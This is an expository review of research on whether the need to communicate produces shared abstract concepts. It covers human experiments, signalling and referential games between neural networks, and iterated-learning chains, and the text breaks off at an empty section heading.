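# Communication pressure and the formation of shared concepts in people and neural networks

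## What is a shared abstract concept, and why might communication produce one?

A concept is a way of grouping cases that a learner uses to recognise new members and decide what to do with them. A child who has the concept of a dog can recognise a breed she has never met, and can guess that it barks and might bite. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have long disagreed about where concepts come from. One view is that the world has regularities, and a mind that observes enough of it will find them. Another is that the need to communicate may push people toward concepts that are abstract and shared, because a grouping that nobody else grasps is of little use for making oneself understood. Researchers have pursued this second idea through laboratory studies of people, models of how languages change, and artificial neural networks that invent their own codes.

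### Concepts, abstraction and sharing

Philosophers often define concepts more strictly than this. In his encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, Nicholas Shea (2024) counts something as a concept only if it can be used in deliberate conscious thought and combine freely with other concepts, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Researchers who study animals usually apply a looser standard, testing whether an animal's responses generalise to a whole category or whether it can learn a relation such as same and different. The looser standard is the workable one for comparing people with neural networks, because there is no agreed test for deliberate thought in a network.

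Abstraction means keeping what many cases have in common and dropping the rest, so that a learner can apply what it knows to new cases. Knowing how to open one particular door is concrete knowledge. The concept of a door handle is more abstract, because it leaves out material, height and colour, and it applies to doors the learner has never seen.

A shared concept is one that two or more learners apply to mostly the same cases, even if they use different words for it, so a French speaker who says "chien" and an English speaker who says "dog" can share a concept. Two English speakers who both say "vegetable" share a concept less fully if only one of them counts tomatoes as vegetables.

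*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much speakers of one language share concepts, using 1,799 people in the United States. Each participant got one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Abraham Lincoln, and judged which member of a pair was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants judged 36 pairs twice each and gave the same answer both times on 88% of them, so they were not guessing. Yet two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. The paper estimates that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct variants of meaning. Participants also expected far more agreement than there was.

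Judging whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale is different from judging whether a bird is a finch, and two people might disagree about the comparison while sorting birds in exactly the same way. Shea distinguishes a concept from the "conceptions" that go with it, meaning the information a thinker stores about the things in question. A patient who wrongly believes that arthritis occurs in muscles still has a concept of arthritis, and can talk to a doctor about it. Marti and colleagues measured something closer to conceptions. Their result is a reason not to infer a shared concept from a shared word, but it doesn't show that people draw the boundaries of "finch" in thirty different places.

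People who communicate must share something, as Shea notes, but it may be quite minimal. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts at all.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that communication produces shared abstract concepts could mean that communication makes concepts more abstract, that it makes them more alike between minds, or that neither can happen without it. These are separate claims. A couple who agree that "the wobbly one" means a certain kitchen chair have come to share a concept, but a concrete one. Two students may each leave a seminar with a more abstract idea of justice, even though their ideas now differ more than before. Voiklis (2008), in *A Thing Is What We Say It Is*, tests "learned better" and "more alike" as separate hypotheses about people who learn in pairs.

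Unlike the other claims, the claim that communication is necessary for forming abstract concepts could be refuted by a single counterexample, a learner that formed one without communicating. Experiments showing that communication helps would not prove that it is necessary, no matter how many there were.

### Freyd's argument from shareability

In 1983 the psychologist Jennifer Freyd suggested that knowledge may be structured as it is because that structure allows "the most efficient sharing of concepts" (quoted in the 2015 blog post *Sharing of Knowledge*). She was questioning an inference that researchers on meaning often made. When people used a set of terms as if their meanings lay in a neat three-dimensional space, researchers would conclude that the brain stores knowledge that way, and perhaps has to. If Freyd is right, a brain that never had to share its knowledge might have stored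 it quite differently.

In *What is Shareability?*, Freyd calls information shareable when it passes easily between individuals without loss of fidelity. Much of what goes on in a mind is hard to share this way, because percepts, images and feelings are often continuous and the words for them are coarse. She argues that as people share knowledge over time, they reorganise it into forms that are more categorical, discrete and open to conscious inspection.

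In *Evolving Social Constraints on Individual Conceptual Representations*, the cognitive scientists Simon Winter and Peter Gärdenfors (1998) illustrate the mechanism with a speaker describing a car. Its shape is close to that of another car the hearer knows, and its colour is close to that of a tomato. The speaker would naturally say that it is shaped like the familiar car and coloured like a tomato. Because this description leaves out the small differences, the hearer pictures a car that is closer to the familiar car in shape, and to a tomato in colour, than the real one is. The same thing happens when the hearer passes the description on. Freyd expected that, over many conversations among many people, this rounding would leave a few dimensions with a few stable values on each. Anything between those values is hard to describe, so people tend not to pass it on.

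Freyd distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak version, which she developed, many structures in thought and language have the form they do partly because people must share them. In the strong version, the forms exist only in the sharing. Even the weak version leaves open when the pressure to share acts. It could act only while a group is exchanging knowledge, it could shape a child's mind in the early years, or it could have shaped the human brain over evolution. Freyd allows that all of these may be true to some degree. The timing matters for experimental design, because if evolution has already built a preference for shareable structure into the brain, a person who learns alone in a laboratory for an hour will show that preference too. Comparing that person with people who talk will then show no difference, even though the thesis is true.

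Winter and Gärdenfors object that, in her grid, Freyd assumes speakers already have shape and colour as separate dimensions, without explaining where these come from or how a speaker chooses between them. Their own explanation compares names, nouns and adjectives, treating every object as a point in a space of qualities. A name picks out a single point, and it works only if both people are acquainted with that object. A noun picks out a cluster of points whose properties tend to go together, as being small, singing, flying and building nests do in birds. Two people who have never seen the same bird can still share the cluster. When all the candidates fall under one noun, as when a child wants one toy block out of a boxful, the speaker needs a property that varies independently of the others, and asks for the red one. On this account, adjectives and the dimensions behind them are the most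 abstract of the three, and people come to use them because they need to tell similar things apart.

Winter and Gärdenfors support their account with evidence that children learn names for basic categories such as dog and chair before they understand words such as "red" or "tall". But we would expect the same order if single dimensions were harder to isolate for reasons unrelated to talking.

### Bengio's argument from the difficulty of learning

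A second argument comes from computer science and depends on how neural networks learn. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit affects the units it feeds. The first layer receives an input, such as a picture, and the last layer produces an answer. To train the network, a program gives it an example, measures the error in its answer, estimates how the error would change if each weight went up or down slightly, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over a great many examples. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the layers between the first and the last. These representations form during training, without an engineer designing them. In networks that learn from pictures, units in early layers tend to respond to edges,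 and units in later layers to corners, parts of objects and whole objects. Inputs that share attributes produce overlapping patterns, so researchers can look for a concept even in a network that has no words.

In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2012) starts from a weakness of this procedure. Small downhill steps lead to a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even if a far better setting exists elsewhere. Bengio supposes that brains also learn by small adjustments and so also get stuck. The problem should be worst for abstract concepts. The pictures that ought to evoke "human", or the situations that ought to evoke "Riemann integral" (a definition from calculus), differ from one another in so many complicated ways that recognising them takes many layers of computation. Adding layers makes the problem of getting stuck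 worse.

Bengio's evidence came from the networks of the time. When researchers trained them from random starting weights, no two computed the same function, which suggests an enormous number of valleys. Adding layers could worsen performance on new examples. But when researchers first trained each layer separately to model its own input, then trained the whole network, they reached much better solutions, in a region that the random starts never found. Bengio interprets this preliminary training as a hint about what the middle layers should compute.

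Bengio argues that people can give each other hints of that kind. Two people look at the same scene and one says a word. The hearer's brain is always predicting what it perceives, and now it has to predict the word too. Surface features of the scene aren't enough to predict it, so the hearer has to form an internal representation that tracks whatever the speaker was tracking. The speaker has sent only a few bits and has no access to the hearer's synapses, but those bits change the problem the hearer is solving, and the place where the hearer was stuck may no longer be a minimum. Bengio adds that people recombine the ideas they receive, much as sexual reproduction recombines genes, and he expects this to speed up a population's search far more than adding solitary searchers would.

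The weakness of those experiments is that no second agent supplied the hint; each layer learned from its own input. They show that guidance helps a deep network, but not whether the guidance has to come from communication. Deep networks have also become easier to train since 2012, and engineers now routinely train much deeper ones from random starting weights. It is still a conjecture that human brains get stuck in the way Bengio describes. Even if he is right, communication isn't strictly necessary, since he grants that evolution may have supplied some visual abstractions, such as simple face detection, and that at least one person had to discover each newer abstraction before anyone could pass it on.

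Freyd and Bengio would expect different experimental results. If Freyd is right, people who must share their knowledge will hold it in fewer and sharper categories than people who need not, and the categories will match across the group. Her thesis doesn't imply that they will understand the world better, and sorting things that vary by degree into sharp categories loses accuracy. Bengio predicts that learners with hints should handle new cases better than learners who see the same data without them. He proposes a simulation in which one population of learners can describe to each other what they observe and another works in isolation, with each group judged by how well its best member handles new examples. He also suggests raising a primate with affection but no guidance to see whether it can survive in the wild. Like Freyd, he expects agreement, because learners who predict one another's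 utterances will drift toward a common language, but in his theory the agreement is mainly a means to better learning.

### Signalling games and referential games

Experiments on either theory need a simple situation with communication pressure, meaning a reward for being understood. The philosopher David Lewis described one in his 1969 book *Convention*. In his signalling game, a sender knows the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees the signal but not the state and must choose an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it.

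Suppose rain and sun are equally likely. A sender sees the weather and waves a red or green flag, and a receiver brings either an umbrella or a sunhat. If the sender waves red for rain and green for sun, and the receiver acts accordingly, they succeed every time. The opposite assignment works equally well. But if the sender always waves red and the receiver ignores the flags and always brings the umbrella, they succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing alone. A reward for being understood therefore doesn't guarantee that a code will appear.

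A code that takes hold is a convention, a pairing of signal and meaning that lasts because members of a group expect one another to use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers' accounts share the idea that conventions are "up to us", not dictated by human nature or the rest of the world. Whether a convention requires a group is now in dispute. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person often forms conventions, as arbitrary habits that coordinate her with her past and future selves. For example, someone who labels boxes in the attic is sending messages to her future self. Freyd had earlier suggested something similar about the subsystems of a single brain. If they are right, even a person working alone is under some pressure to be understood, which makes the claim that communication is necessary harder to test on people.

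Most of the experiments use a variant called the referential game, in which a speaker sees a target and sends a message, and a listener must use the message to pick out the target. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a version for neural networks. The sender network receives two photographs of things from different categories, such as a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol that has no preassigned meaning. The receiver network gets the symbol and both photographs in random order, and chooses one photograph. If it chooses the target, both networks receive a reward, and training makes the choices that led to the reward more likely.

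### What a successful code can leave out

Suppose the targets come in 5 shapes and 6 colours, making 30 kinds of object. One pair of players gives each kind its own arbitrary label. They need 30 labels, and they have no way to ask for a green star if none came up in training. Another pair uses a compositional code, in which parts of the message stand for parts of the meaning. They need only 11 words, five for shapes and six for colours, and they can say "green star" before either of them has seen one. A newcomer who knows that the colour comes first could learn all 11 words from six well-chosen examples and then name the other 24 kinds without help. If a seventh colour were added, this pair would need one new word, while the first pair would need five new labels.

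On the 30 familiar kinds, however, both pairs can score perfectly, so the reward alone gives them no reason to prefer 11 words to 30. Any such preference has to come from something else. Bailey, Child and Weyde review roughly ten years of work on networks in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* and conclude that compositional codes clearly require a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings.

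Researchers usually measure how much of this structure a code has by its topographic similarity, the correlation between how far apart meanings are and how far apart their messages are. For example, two codes might each describe the same four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. In code 1, their messages are *ac*, *as*, *bc* and *bs*, so the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Code 2 swaps the messages for the two squares, so the red square is *bs* and the blue square is *as*. The distance between two objects is the number of properties in which they differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of differing letters.

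| Pair of objects | Distance in meaning | Distance in code 1 | Distance in code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For code 1, the distances in meaning and in message are identical, so their correlation is 1. For code 2, the correlation is −0.5. But both codes have exactly one message per object, so players who know either code will communicate perfectly with it.

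The measure can give misleading scores. Code 2 scores −0.5, even though its second letter always gives the shape and its first letter follows an odd but consistent rule, in which "a" means red before "c" and blue before "s". Lazaridou and Baroni point out that topographic similarity doesn't show which rule a code follows, and Bailey and colleagues want to extend it to codes with synonyms or free word order. With a small set of objects, a code can also score well by chance. Of the 24 ways to assign these four messages to these four objects, 8 score 1, so a code drawn at random has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

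Success in the game therefore does not show that the players have a concept. Players who use code 2 need no concept of red, since no part of their messages stands for red, and they could have memorised the four objects separately. With photographs they might need even less, because two networks could in principle win by signalling which picture is brighter. A researcher would have to see how a player handles a new red object, such as a red triangle, before crediting it with the concept of red.

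## Do people who communicate form more abstract and more similar concepts?

Psychologists usually test whether communication makes concepts more abstract by giving the same problem to people working alone and to people working together. But a pair has two chances to find an idea, so pairs would do better than individuals even if talking made no difference. Schwartz (1995), in *The Emergence of Abstract Representations in Dyad Problem Solving*, calculated how much better. If a person working alone finds an abstraction with probability p, two people working independently both miss it with probability (1 − p)², so at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Pairs have to beat this figure before their results are evidence that talking helped.

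### Pairs and the gear problem

In Schwartz's first experiment, secondary school students were given the direction of the first gear in a row of linked gears and had to work out which way the last one would turn. A student can do this by imagining each gear pushing the next, or by using a "parity rule". Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even. This rule is an abstraction because it uses only the number of gears, so it works as well for 101 gears as for five.

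About 14% of the students who worked alone found the rule, compared with 58% of the pairs. If two students worked independently, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.86², or 26%, less than half the pairs' rate. Schwartz suggests that two people tend to see a problem differently, and that to work together they need a representation that fits both views. Such a representation is likely to be abstract, because it has to leave out details that belong to only one view. Freyd makes a similar argument, but attributes the loss of detail to the coarseness of words rather than to differences between the partners' views.

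The benchmark assumes that students think the same way with a partner as they do alone, which may be false. Having to explain their thinking might make students put into words what they would otherwise have pictured. If so, any partner who listens could have the same effect.

The 14% found the rule with nobody to talk to, so a person can form this abstraction without discussing it. Schwartz and John Black claimed in a 1996 study of gear problems that people can learn abstract rules by running a physical system in their imagination (summarised in Davies, 2002). But the 14% had years of conversation and schooling and already knew about odd and even numbers, so their success doesn't show that somebody who had never communicated would find the rule.

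More talk isn't always better, either. In *Interaction, cognitive diversity and abstraction*, Tylén, Philipsen and colleagues (2018) gave the gear problem to individuals, to pairs, and to people who started alone and joined a partner midway. Pairs did better than individuals, but the people who started alone and joined a partner did best. The team had suspected that conversation can make partners' ideas alike before either has formed their own impression. If so, the pressure to agree can conflict with the pressure to abstract.

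### Sorting aliens by a hidden rule

Someone who states the parity rule has clearly found it, but with most concepts it is harder to tell whether a person has grasped a rule or memorised examples. *The Social Route to Abstraction* (Tylén, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by testing transfer. Individuals and groups learned to sort pictures into categories over three sessions of increasing complexity. After each session they sorted new pictures that looked different from the training pictures but had the same relations among their features. An early report on this work, *Interaction, abstraction and complexity* (Tylén, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2016), describes the pictures as aliens that differed in features such as the shape and colour of their body parts.

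Transfer shows whether someone has learned an abstract rule or only memorised examples. Suppose an alien is dangerous if its arms and legs are the same colour. Someone who had learned this rule could sort aliens in colours she had never seen, while someone who had only memorised that red arms with red legs mean danger could not.

The 2023 study also compared people with simulated learners that worked from stored examples, without looking for a rule. Groups did better in training than either the individuals or the simulated learners. They were also more likely to sort the new-looking pictures correctly, especially in the most complex session. This second result is stronger evidence of abstraction. Several people can remember more examples between them than one person can, which would help in training but much less with pictures that don't resemble the examples.

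Better transfer alone doesn't pass Schwartz's test, since a single member can find the rule for the whole group. But Tylén and colleagues also found that groups performed better when their members' contributions differed more in meaning. That fits the idea that people abstract by reconciling different views, although more varied talk also makes it more likely that someone happens to say the right thing.

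### Is it the talk or the second set of experiences?

If varied views matter, varying what people know before they meet should produce the benefit. *Abstraction and Cognitive Flexibility in Collective Problem Solving* (Fjaellingsdal, Vesper and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 225 participants, who had to save friendly aliens and kill dangerous ones, and learned after each choice whether they had been right. The 32 aliens differed in five features with two values each, such as green or blue, arms up or down, and spots or no spots.

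Under every rule, an alien was dangerous if it had trait A and also had B or C (or both). In one version, dangerous aliens had their arms up and had spots, slim legs or both. Knowing that the rule had this form would greatly narrow the possibilities. If A, B and C are values of three different features, only 240 rules have this form, whereas there are over four billion ways to divide 32 aliens into friendly and dangerous.

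Everyone trained alone for 14 minutes on one version of the rule. Some participants then continued alone for 21 minutes. Others joined a partner who had trained on either the same version or a different one, and the two could talk freely at a shared computer. In this second phase, everyone faced a new version, which changed without warning after ten correct answers in a row or seven minutes.

Pairs with different training did best, followed by pairs with the same training and then individuals, but the differences were small. Compared with pairs with the same training, the odds of a correct answer were 1.14 times as high for pairs with different training and 0.85 times as high for individuals. If pairs with the same training had been right 70% of the time, pairs with different training would have been right about 73% of the time and individuals about 66%.

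Fjaellingsdal and colleagues accept that two people might beat one simply because they can keep track of more information, but point out that this can't explain why one kind of pair beat the other. They propose that partners compared what they had learned in training, noticed that the two rules had the same form, and guessed that new rules would have it too.

The evidence for that last step is weaker. The researchers expected pairs with different training to recover faster each time the rule changed, but their advantage stayed about the same throughout. The researchers count this lasting advantage as support, but it would also appear if those pairs were a little better at learning each rule from scratch. Those pairs also didn't make significantly fewer errors from sticking to the old rule.

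Another, simpler explanation is that the pairs benefited from having seen two versions of the rule instead of one. A single person who had trained on both could make the same comparison alone. The experiment didn't include such a person, so it shows that varied experience helps a pair, but not that the experience has to come from two people. On this explanation, conversation gives people examples they haven't seen themselves. That would still be important, since no one can see every example, but it would differ from the role Schwartz had in mind.

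Voiklis and Corter (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom*, came closer to isolating the effect of conversation. Their participants learned to classify imaginary creatures into four categories that depended on combinations of features. Some discussed the creatures with a remote partner, some recorded spoken descriptions for their own later use, and some worked in silence. Those who talked with a partner learned the categories better and spread their attention over more features. Those who recorded descriptions for themselves did no better than those who worked in silence.

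This result counts against the worry that a partner helps only by getting people to put things into words. *Convention for One* suggests that a person who labels boxes for her future self is communicating too. If messages to oneself exerted the same pressure as messages to others, the recordings should have helped. Perhaps they didn't because people remember roughly what they meant, and so can understand their own bad descriptions. A partner can ask what a description means, but can also notice a feature that the speaker missed, and comparing dialogue with monologue doesn't separate these two benefits.

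The presence of another person seems to do little by itself. In *The impact of social interaction on abstract concepts*, Goriachun, Mirault and colleagues (2026) had 20 pairs and 20 individuals judge 100 French nouns, deciding in one task whether each word was social and in another whether it was abstract or concrete. Partners sat face to face without speaking and saw after each word whether they had agreed. They were slower overall than people working alone. When judging whether words were social, partners were more accurate on abstract social words such as "culture" than on concrete social ones, but people working alone were not. When judging whether words were abstract, partners made more errors on the abstract social words than individuals did. Everyone already knew the words, so the study tested how people use abstract concepts, not how they form them. The same is true of two earlier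 findings that Goriachun and colleagues review. People ask for more help when guessing an abstract concept than a concrete one, and they take more turns when talking about abstract concepts.

### Do partners' categories become more alike?

A pair can find a better rule without their concepts becoming more similar, so researchers have to test similarity separately. Markman and Makin (1998), in *Referential Communication and Category Acquisition*, found that people who had built LEGO models together, which required them to refer to the pieces, later sorted the pieces more similarly than people who had not communicated. Researchers have taken this to support Freyd's view that communication imposes structure on things that had no obvious structure.

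Silvey, Kirby and Smith (2013), in *Communication Leads to the Emergence of Sub-optimal Category Structures*, tested that view using shapes with no obvious boundaries between categories. They drew four random five-cornered shapes and blended them gradually into one another to get 25 images. Twenty students working alone grouped the images by similarity and labelled each group with a nonsense word such as "zipi" or "gisa", using as many words as they liked.

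Ten pairs played a referential game with the same images and the same kind of words. The sender sent a single word, and the receiver chose among all 25 images. The pair scored 15 points for the right image and fewer points the further the choice was from it, with a minimum of one. They played 100 turns, swapping roles after each one. The researchers identified each person's categories from the words that person used in the second half of the game.

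A pair could score perfectly with 25 words, one for each image, but few people can remember that many. With fewer words, a pair does best by using each word for an equal-sized group of neighbouring images, so that even a wrong guess is close to the right image. Silvey and colleagues reasoned that if communication produces categories that are easy to share, the pairs should divide the images in roughly this way.

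People who communicated did not form more abstract or more similar concepts. They used 9.95 categories on average, against 6 for people working alone, and their categories were less equal in size. The gap between a communicating participant's largest and smallest category was 1.54 times their average category size, against 1.17 times for people working alone. Some words covered images from separate parts of the range. Partners' categories were not significantly more alike than those of people who had never communicated. On one of two measures, partners agreed slightly more with each other than with members of other pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Pairs whose categories matched better did not reliably score better.

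"Sub-optimal" here means worse than the best system with the same number of words, so a sub-optimal system can still identify the exact target more often than the best system with fewer words. If both players know the categories perfectly and the receiver guesses at random within the category, her chance of hitting the exact target is the number of categories divided by 25, however unequal they are. That is 40% with ten categories and 24% with six. Unequal categories do make her misses worse, but she misses less often when there are more words. The pairs had therefore been pushed toward something useful, but not toward abstraction, because ten categories for 25 images keep more detail than six. Nor had they been pushed toward the smaller set of stable values that Freyd's thesis would lead us to expect.

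Silvey and colleagues attribute the uneven categories to the demands on memory. Players had to remember which word went with which images for the whole hour, and when asked afterwards to draw the images they remembered, they could typically draw only two to five. These striking images seem to have served as reference points that both players could find without agreeing on them first. A word that succeeded early then became a convention, and changing it later would have done more harm than good. Players could therefore do well on a few images while their categories for the rest stayed vague and different from their partner's, which would explain why success and similarity were not correlated.

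The researchers also admit that their two conditions differed in more than communication. The people working alone spent only about 15 minutes on the task, had nothing to remember, and had no reason to want many categories. A fairer comparison would give them the same time and the same memory load. With only ten pairs, the study could also have missed a modest gain in similarity. It is good evidence that communicating does not guarantee well-organised categories, but only weak evidence that it leaves people's categories as different as before. (In 2019 Silvey and colleagues published a further study, which added new learners.)

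A study of brain activity points the other way. In *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* (Moerel et al., 2025), 24 pairs agreed on rules for sorting shapes into four groups. Partners could talk while settling the rules but then sat back to back and sorted in silence (ScienceAlert, *Our Brains Really Are in Sync When We Collaborate With Others*). The researchers recorded each person's brain activity with scalp electrodes and compared how the patterns in the two brains varied from shape to shape.

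For about the first 180 milliseconds after a shape appeared, strangers matched as well as partners, as expected if the match came from seeing the same thing. After 200 milliseconds only real partners matched, and the match improved with practice. Real partners also matched better than people from different pairs who had independently chosen the same rules, so having the same rule can't be the whole explanation. The recordings don't show what the extra similarity consisted of. Partners may have shared a finer understanding of the categories, or only a habit of checking colour before shape. Unlike Silvey's players, these pairs had explicitly agreed on their rules before they began, which makes similar categories far less surprising.

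### Larger groups and ready-made labels

Studying only pairs may also miss how concepts become widely shared. In *The Social Network Dynamics of Category Formation*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola compared networks of 2, 6, 8, 24 and 50 people who had to develop categories for unfamiliar things that varied continuously. They found that communication could make the category systems of separate groups either diverge or converge, depending on group size. In large networks, words that were slightly more frequent at the start became far more likely to spread.

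A simplified example shows how size can have this effect. Suppose that 60% of people are inclined to draw a boundary in one place and 40% in another, and that each group settles on whatever most of its members prefer. A group of three will choose the popular boundary about 65% of the time, so two such groups will agree with each other only 54% of the time. A group of 51 will choose it about 93% of the time, and two such groups will agree about 87% of the time. Individual inclinations are the same in both cases, but the larger group is less likely to have an unusual majority. Real conversation is more complicated than a vote, but the example shows why similar categories in two distant societies don't prove that people arrive at them without communicating. People in both societies may share a weak bias that communication within a large group turns into a consensus.

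Most people learn words for categories that others have already settled, rather than negotiating the categories themselves. In *Verbal labels promote representational alignment in the absence of communication*, Suffill and Lupyan tested how such words affect people who don't discuss them. Three groups of people sorted unfamiliar shapes by similarity. Two of the groups had already seen the shapes in a simple matching task, and one of these also saw each shape with one of two made-up category names. The people who saw the names sorted the shapes more categorically and more like one another than the people who had seen the same shapes without names.

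*The role of shared labels and experiences in representational alignment*, a paper from a 2024 machine learning workshop, describes neural network simulations that address the same question. Simulated learners that saw more similar sets of images formed more similar representations. When the learners also received category names, their representations became even more similar, and it mattered much less whether they had seen similar images.

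Labels can therefore make people's concepts more alike without any conversation between them. But the experimenter was in effect communicating with the participants through the names, which carried information about an existing grouping, like the hints in Bengio's theory. The nonsense words in Silvey's experiment carried no such information, so players had to invent the grouping themselves. Passing on an existing grouping may be much easier than creating one, and much of the similarity between adults' concepts may come from having learned the same words rather than from having talked to each other.

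### How partners build up names for larger units

Partners create new units together when they talk about a recurring task. Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in two experiments with toy blocks, reported in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*. In the online experiment, an instructor saw a picture of two towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, and typed directions to a builder who couldn't see it. The same three towers appeared in different combinations over twelve trials. The researchers analyzed 49 pairs, having excluded 24 others for poor accuracy, confusion or lack of fluency in English.

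In the first round, one instructor described part of a scene as "two blocks placed horizontally side by side". By the fourth round, the message for the tower was "upside down U one spot from left". Across all pairs, mentions of individual blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, and mentions of whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1, out of a possible two. Messages got shorter, but the builders became more accurate. The overlap between what they built and the target rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

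In the other experiment, 20 pairs worked in separate rooms with augmented reality headsets, so the builder could only hear the instructor's voice and see her hands. Each tower now consisted of three LEGO blocks. In the first round, instructors tended to describe the blocks before naming the tower, as if to define the name. In later rounds, they used the name near the start. The share of speaking time spent on whole towers rose from 12% to 27%, and the share of towers built correctly rose from 74% to 98%.

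The builders' behavior changed too. At first, 19 of the 20 placed the blocks on the grid one at a time, but by the last round, 11 of them assembled the whole tower before setting it down. This is the best sign in the study that the new names went with a new way of grouping the blocks, since a builder could have kept placing them one at a time whatever the instructor called the tower.

In the online experiment, however, different pairs' vocabularies became less similar from beginning to end. This doesn't mean that their concepts diverged, because two pairs can call the same tower by different names and still share the concept. But a convention that works perfectly within one pair might be useless to another.

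It is also unclear how much of the grouping came from communicating. Neither experiment included people who built the same towers alone, and someone who has built a C-shape three times may well think of it as one thing even without having to describe it. Two of the three LEGO towers looked like letters, so partners already shared a concept that fitted them. Instructors agreed less on a name for the third, which they called "T" 36 times, "cross" 21 times and "tree" four times. The pairs did form larger units, but that is only part of abstraction, and since no new kinds of tower appeared, the study doesn't show that they could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar cases.

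### How far adults share their concepts

One would expect adults who have talked with others for decades to have much more similar concepts than two students who have talked for an hour. The findings depend on whether researchers look at names or at similarity, and on whether they compare individuals or whole communities.

*Knowing Versus Naming* (Malt, Sloman and colleagues, 1999) compared how speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named and sorted 60 everyday containers of the kind that English speakers call bottles, jars and boxes. The three languages grouped the containers under names quite differently, but when participants sorted them by similarity, the results were much the same for speakers of all three languages.

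Speakers who had never shared a language saw the same similarities among containers, which counts against the idea that communication creates the similarities people see. This suggests that we learn a good deal about objects by looking at and handling them, and that names are conventions added to that knowledge. But containers may be easier than most concepts to learn this way, since anyone can see and pick up a jar. People can't see or pick up justice or a tax rebate, so they depend much more on what others say to learn concepts like these.

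Malt and colleagues compared the combined judgements of each language community, whereas Marti and colleagues compared individual Americans and found little agreement about what resembles what. Both findings can be true because combining many people's answers largely cancels out individual differences, so two communities can look almost identical even if their members often disagree. People within a community can therefore talk successfully for a lifetime while differing in ways that seldom come up, much as Silvey's players scored well on a few striking images without agreeing about the rest.

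## What happens to categories when a language is passed to new learners?

The players in Silvey's game had to invent their categories, but few people outside a laboratory do. Children learn words from parents who learned them from their own parents, and each learner has to guess where a word stops applying from the examples they hear. Linguists call this iterated learning, in which a person acquires a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it in the same way. If learners tend to guess in similar ways, the effects of their guesses accumulate, and after enough generations a language may have categories that nobody chose.

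### Why hearing only part of a language favours rules

In the late 1990s, researchers began to simulate iterated learning on computers. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes the design these simulations shared. A first learner trains on random pairings of signals and meanings, then produces its own signals. A second learner works out a language from some of these and produces the examples for a third. No learner hears the whole language, a limit called the transmission bottleneck, so each has to guess the signals for the meanings it missed. The learners ranged from neural networks to programs that searched for grammatical rules, but in all these models random languages became compositional over time. Up to a point, this happened faster when each learner heard less.

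Names that follow a rule tend to outlast names that don't, even if nobody is trying to improve the language. Suppose a language has names for 27 pictures, and each learner hears the names of 14 of them, chosen at random. A name that follows no rule lasts only if every learner happens to hear it. The chance of that is 14/27 for one learner, but only about one in 700 for ten learners in a row. Now suppose that nine of the pictures show something moving horizontally, and that the language has one name for all nine. A learner who hears this name a few times can guess the rest, and the chance of never hearing it is less than one in 6,000. When a learner wrongly extends a rule to a new picture, the next learner may also hear one more example of the rule.

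### Chains of learners in the laboratory

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested this on people, using the same numbers. Each of their 27 pictures showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first participant learned random labels for 14 of the pictures, supposedly from an alien language, and then typed labels for all 27. The next participant learned 14 of those answers, and so on through ten people. Participants didn't know that they were learning from one another, and many didn't realise that the test included new pictures.

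In all four chains, the languages became much easier to learn. The researchers scored how much each participant's labels differed from the previous participant's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). This score fell by an average of 0.75 over the course of a chain. Late in some chains, participants reproduced all 27 labels perfectly, including the 13 they had never seen.

They could do this because few words were left to learn. Each chain started with 27 words, and the four chains ended with two, four, five and four. In one of them, the last three participants called everything that moved horizontally *tuge* and everything that spiralled *poi*, and named bouncing things by their shape. A word like *tuge* is abstract in that a learner can apply it to a new picture whatever its colour or shape, but a speaker can't use it to distinguish a red square from a blue circle. Distinctions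 of colour disappeared from all four chains, and one participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". Participants reached this kind of abstraction by discarding distinctions they didn't need, since they never had to tell anyone which picture they meant.

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues filtered the language before passing it on. If a participant had used one word for several pictures, the next participant saw the word with only one of them. The filter roughly imitated the way a confused listener would stop ambiguous words from spreading. The four languages ended with 12, 12, 16 and 23 words. In one chain, nearly every word came to have a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for motion, though participants didn't know about the filter and hadn't set out to design such a code. None of the chains ended with a different word for every picture, so filtering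 didn't fully prevent the collapse.

Kirby and colleagues argue that participants weren't just imposing the structure of their native language, because then both experiments should have produced the same kind of structure. This is a good argument against native language as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that participants found colour, shape and motion for themselves, since the experimenters built the pictures from exactly these three features.

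### New learners combined with communication

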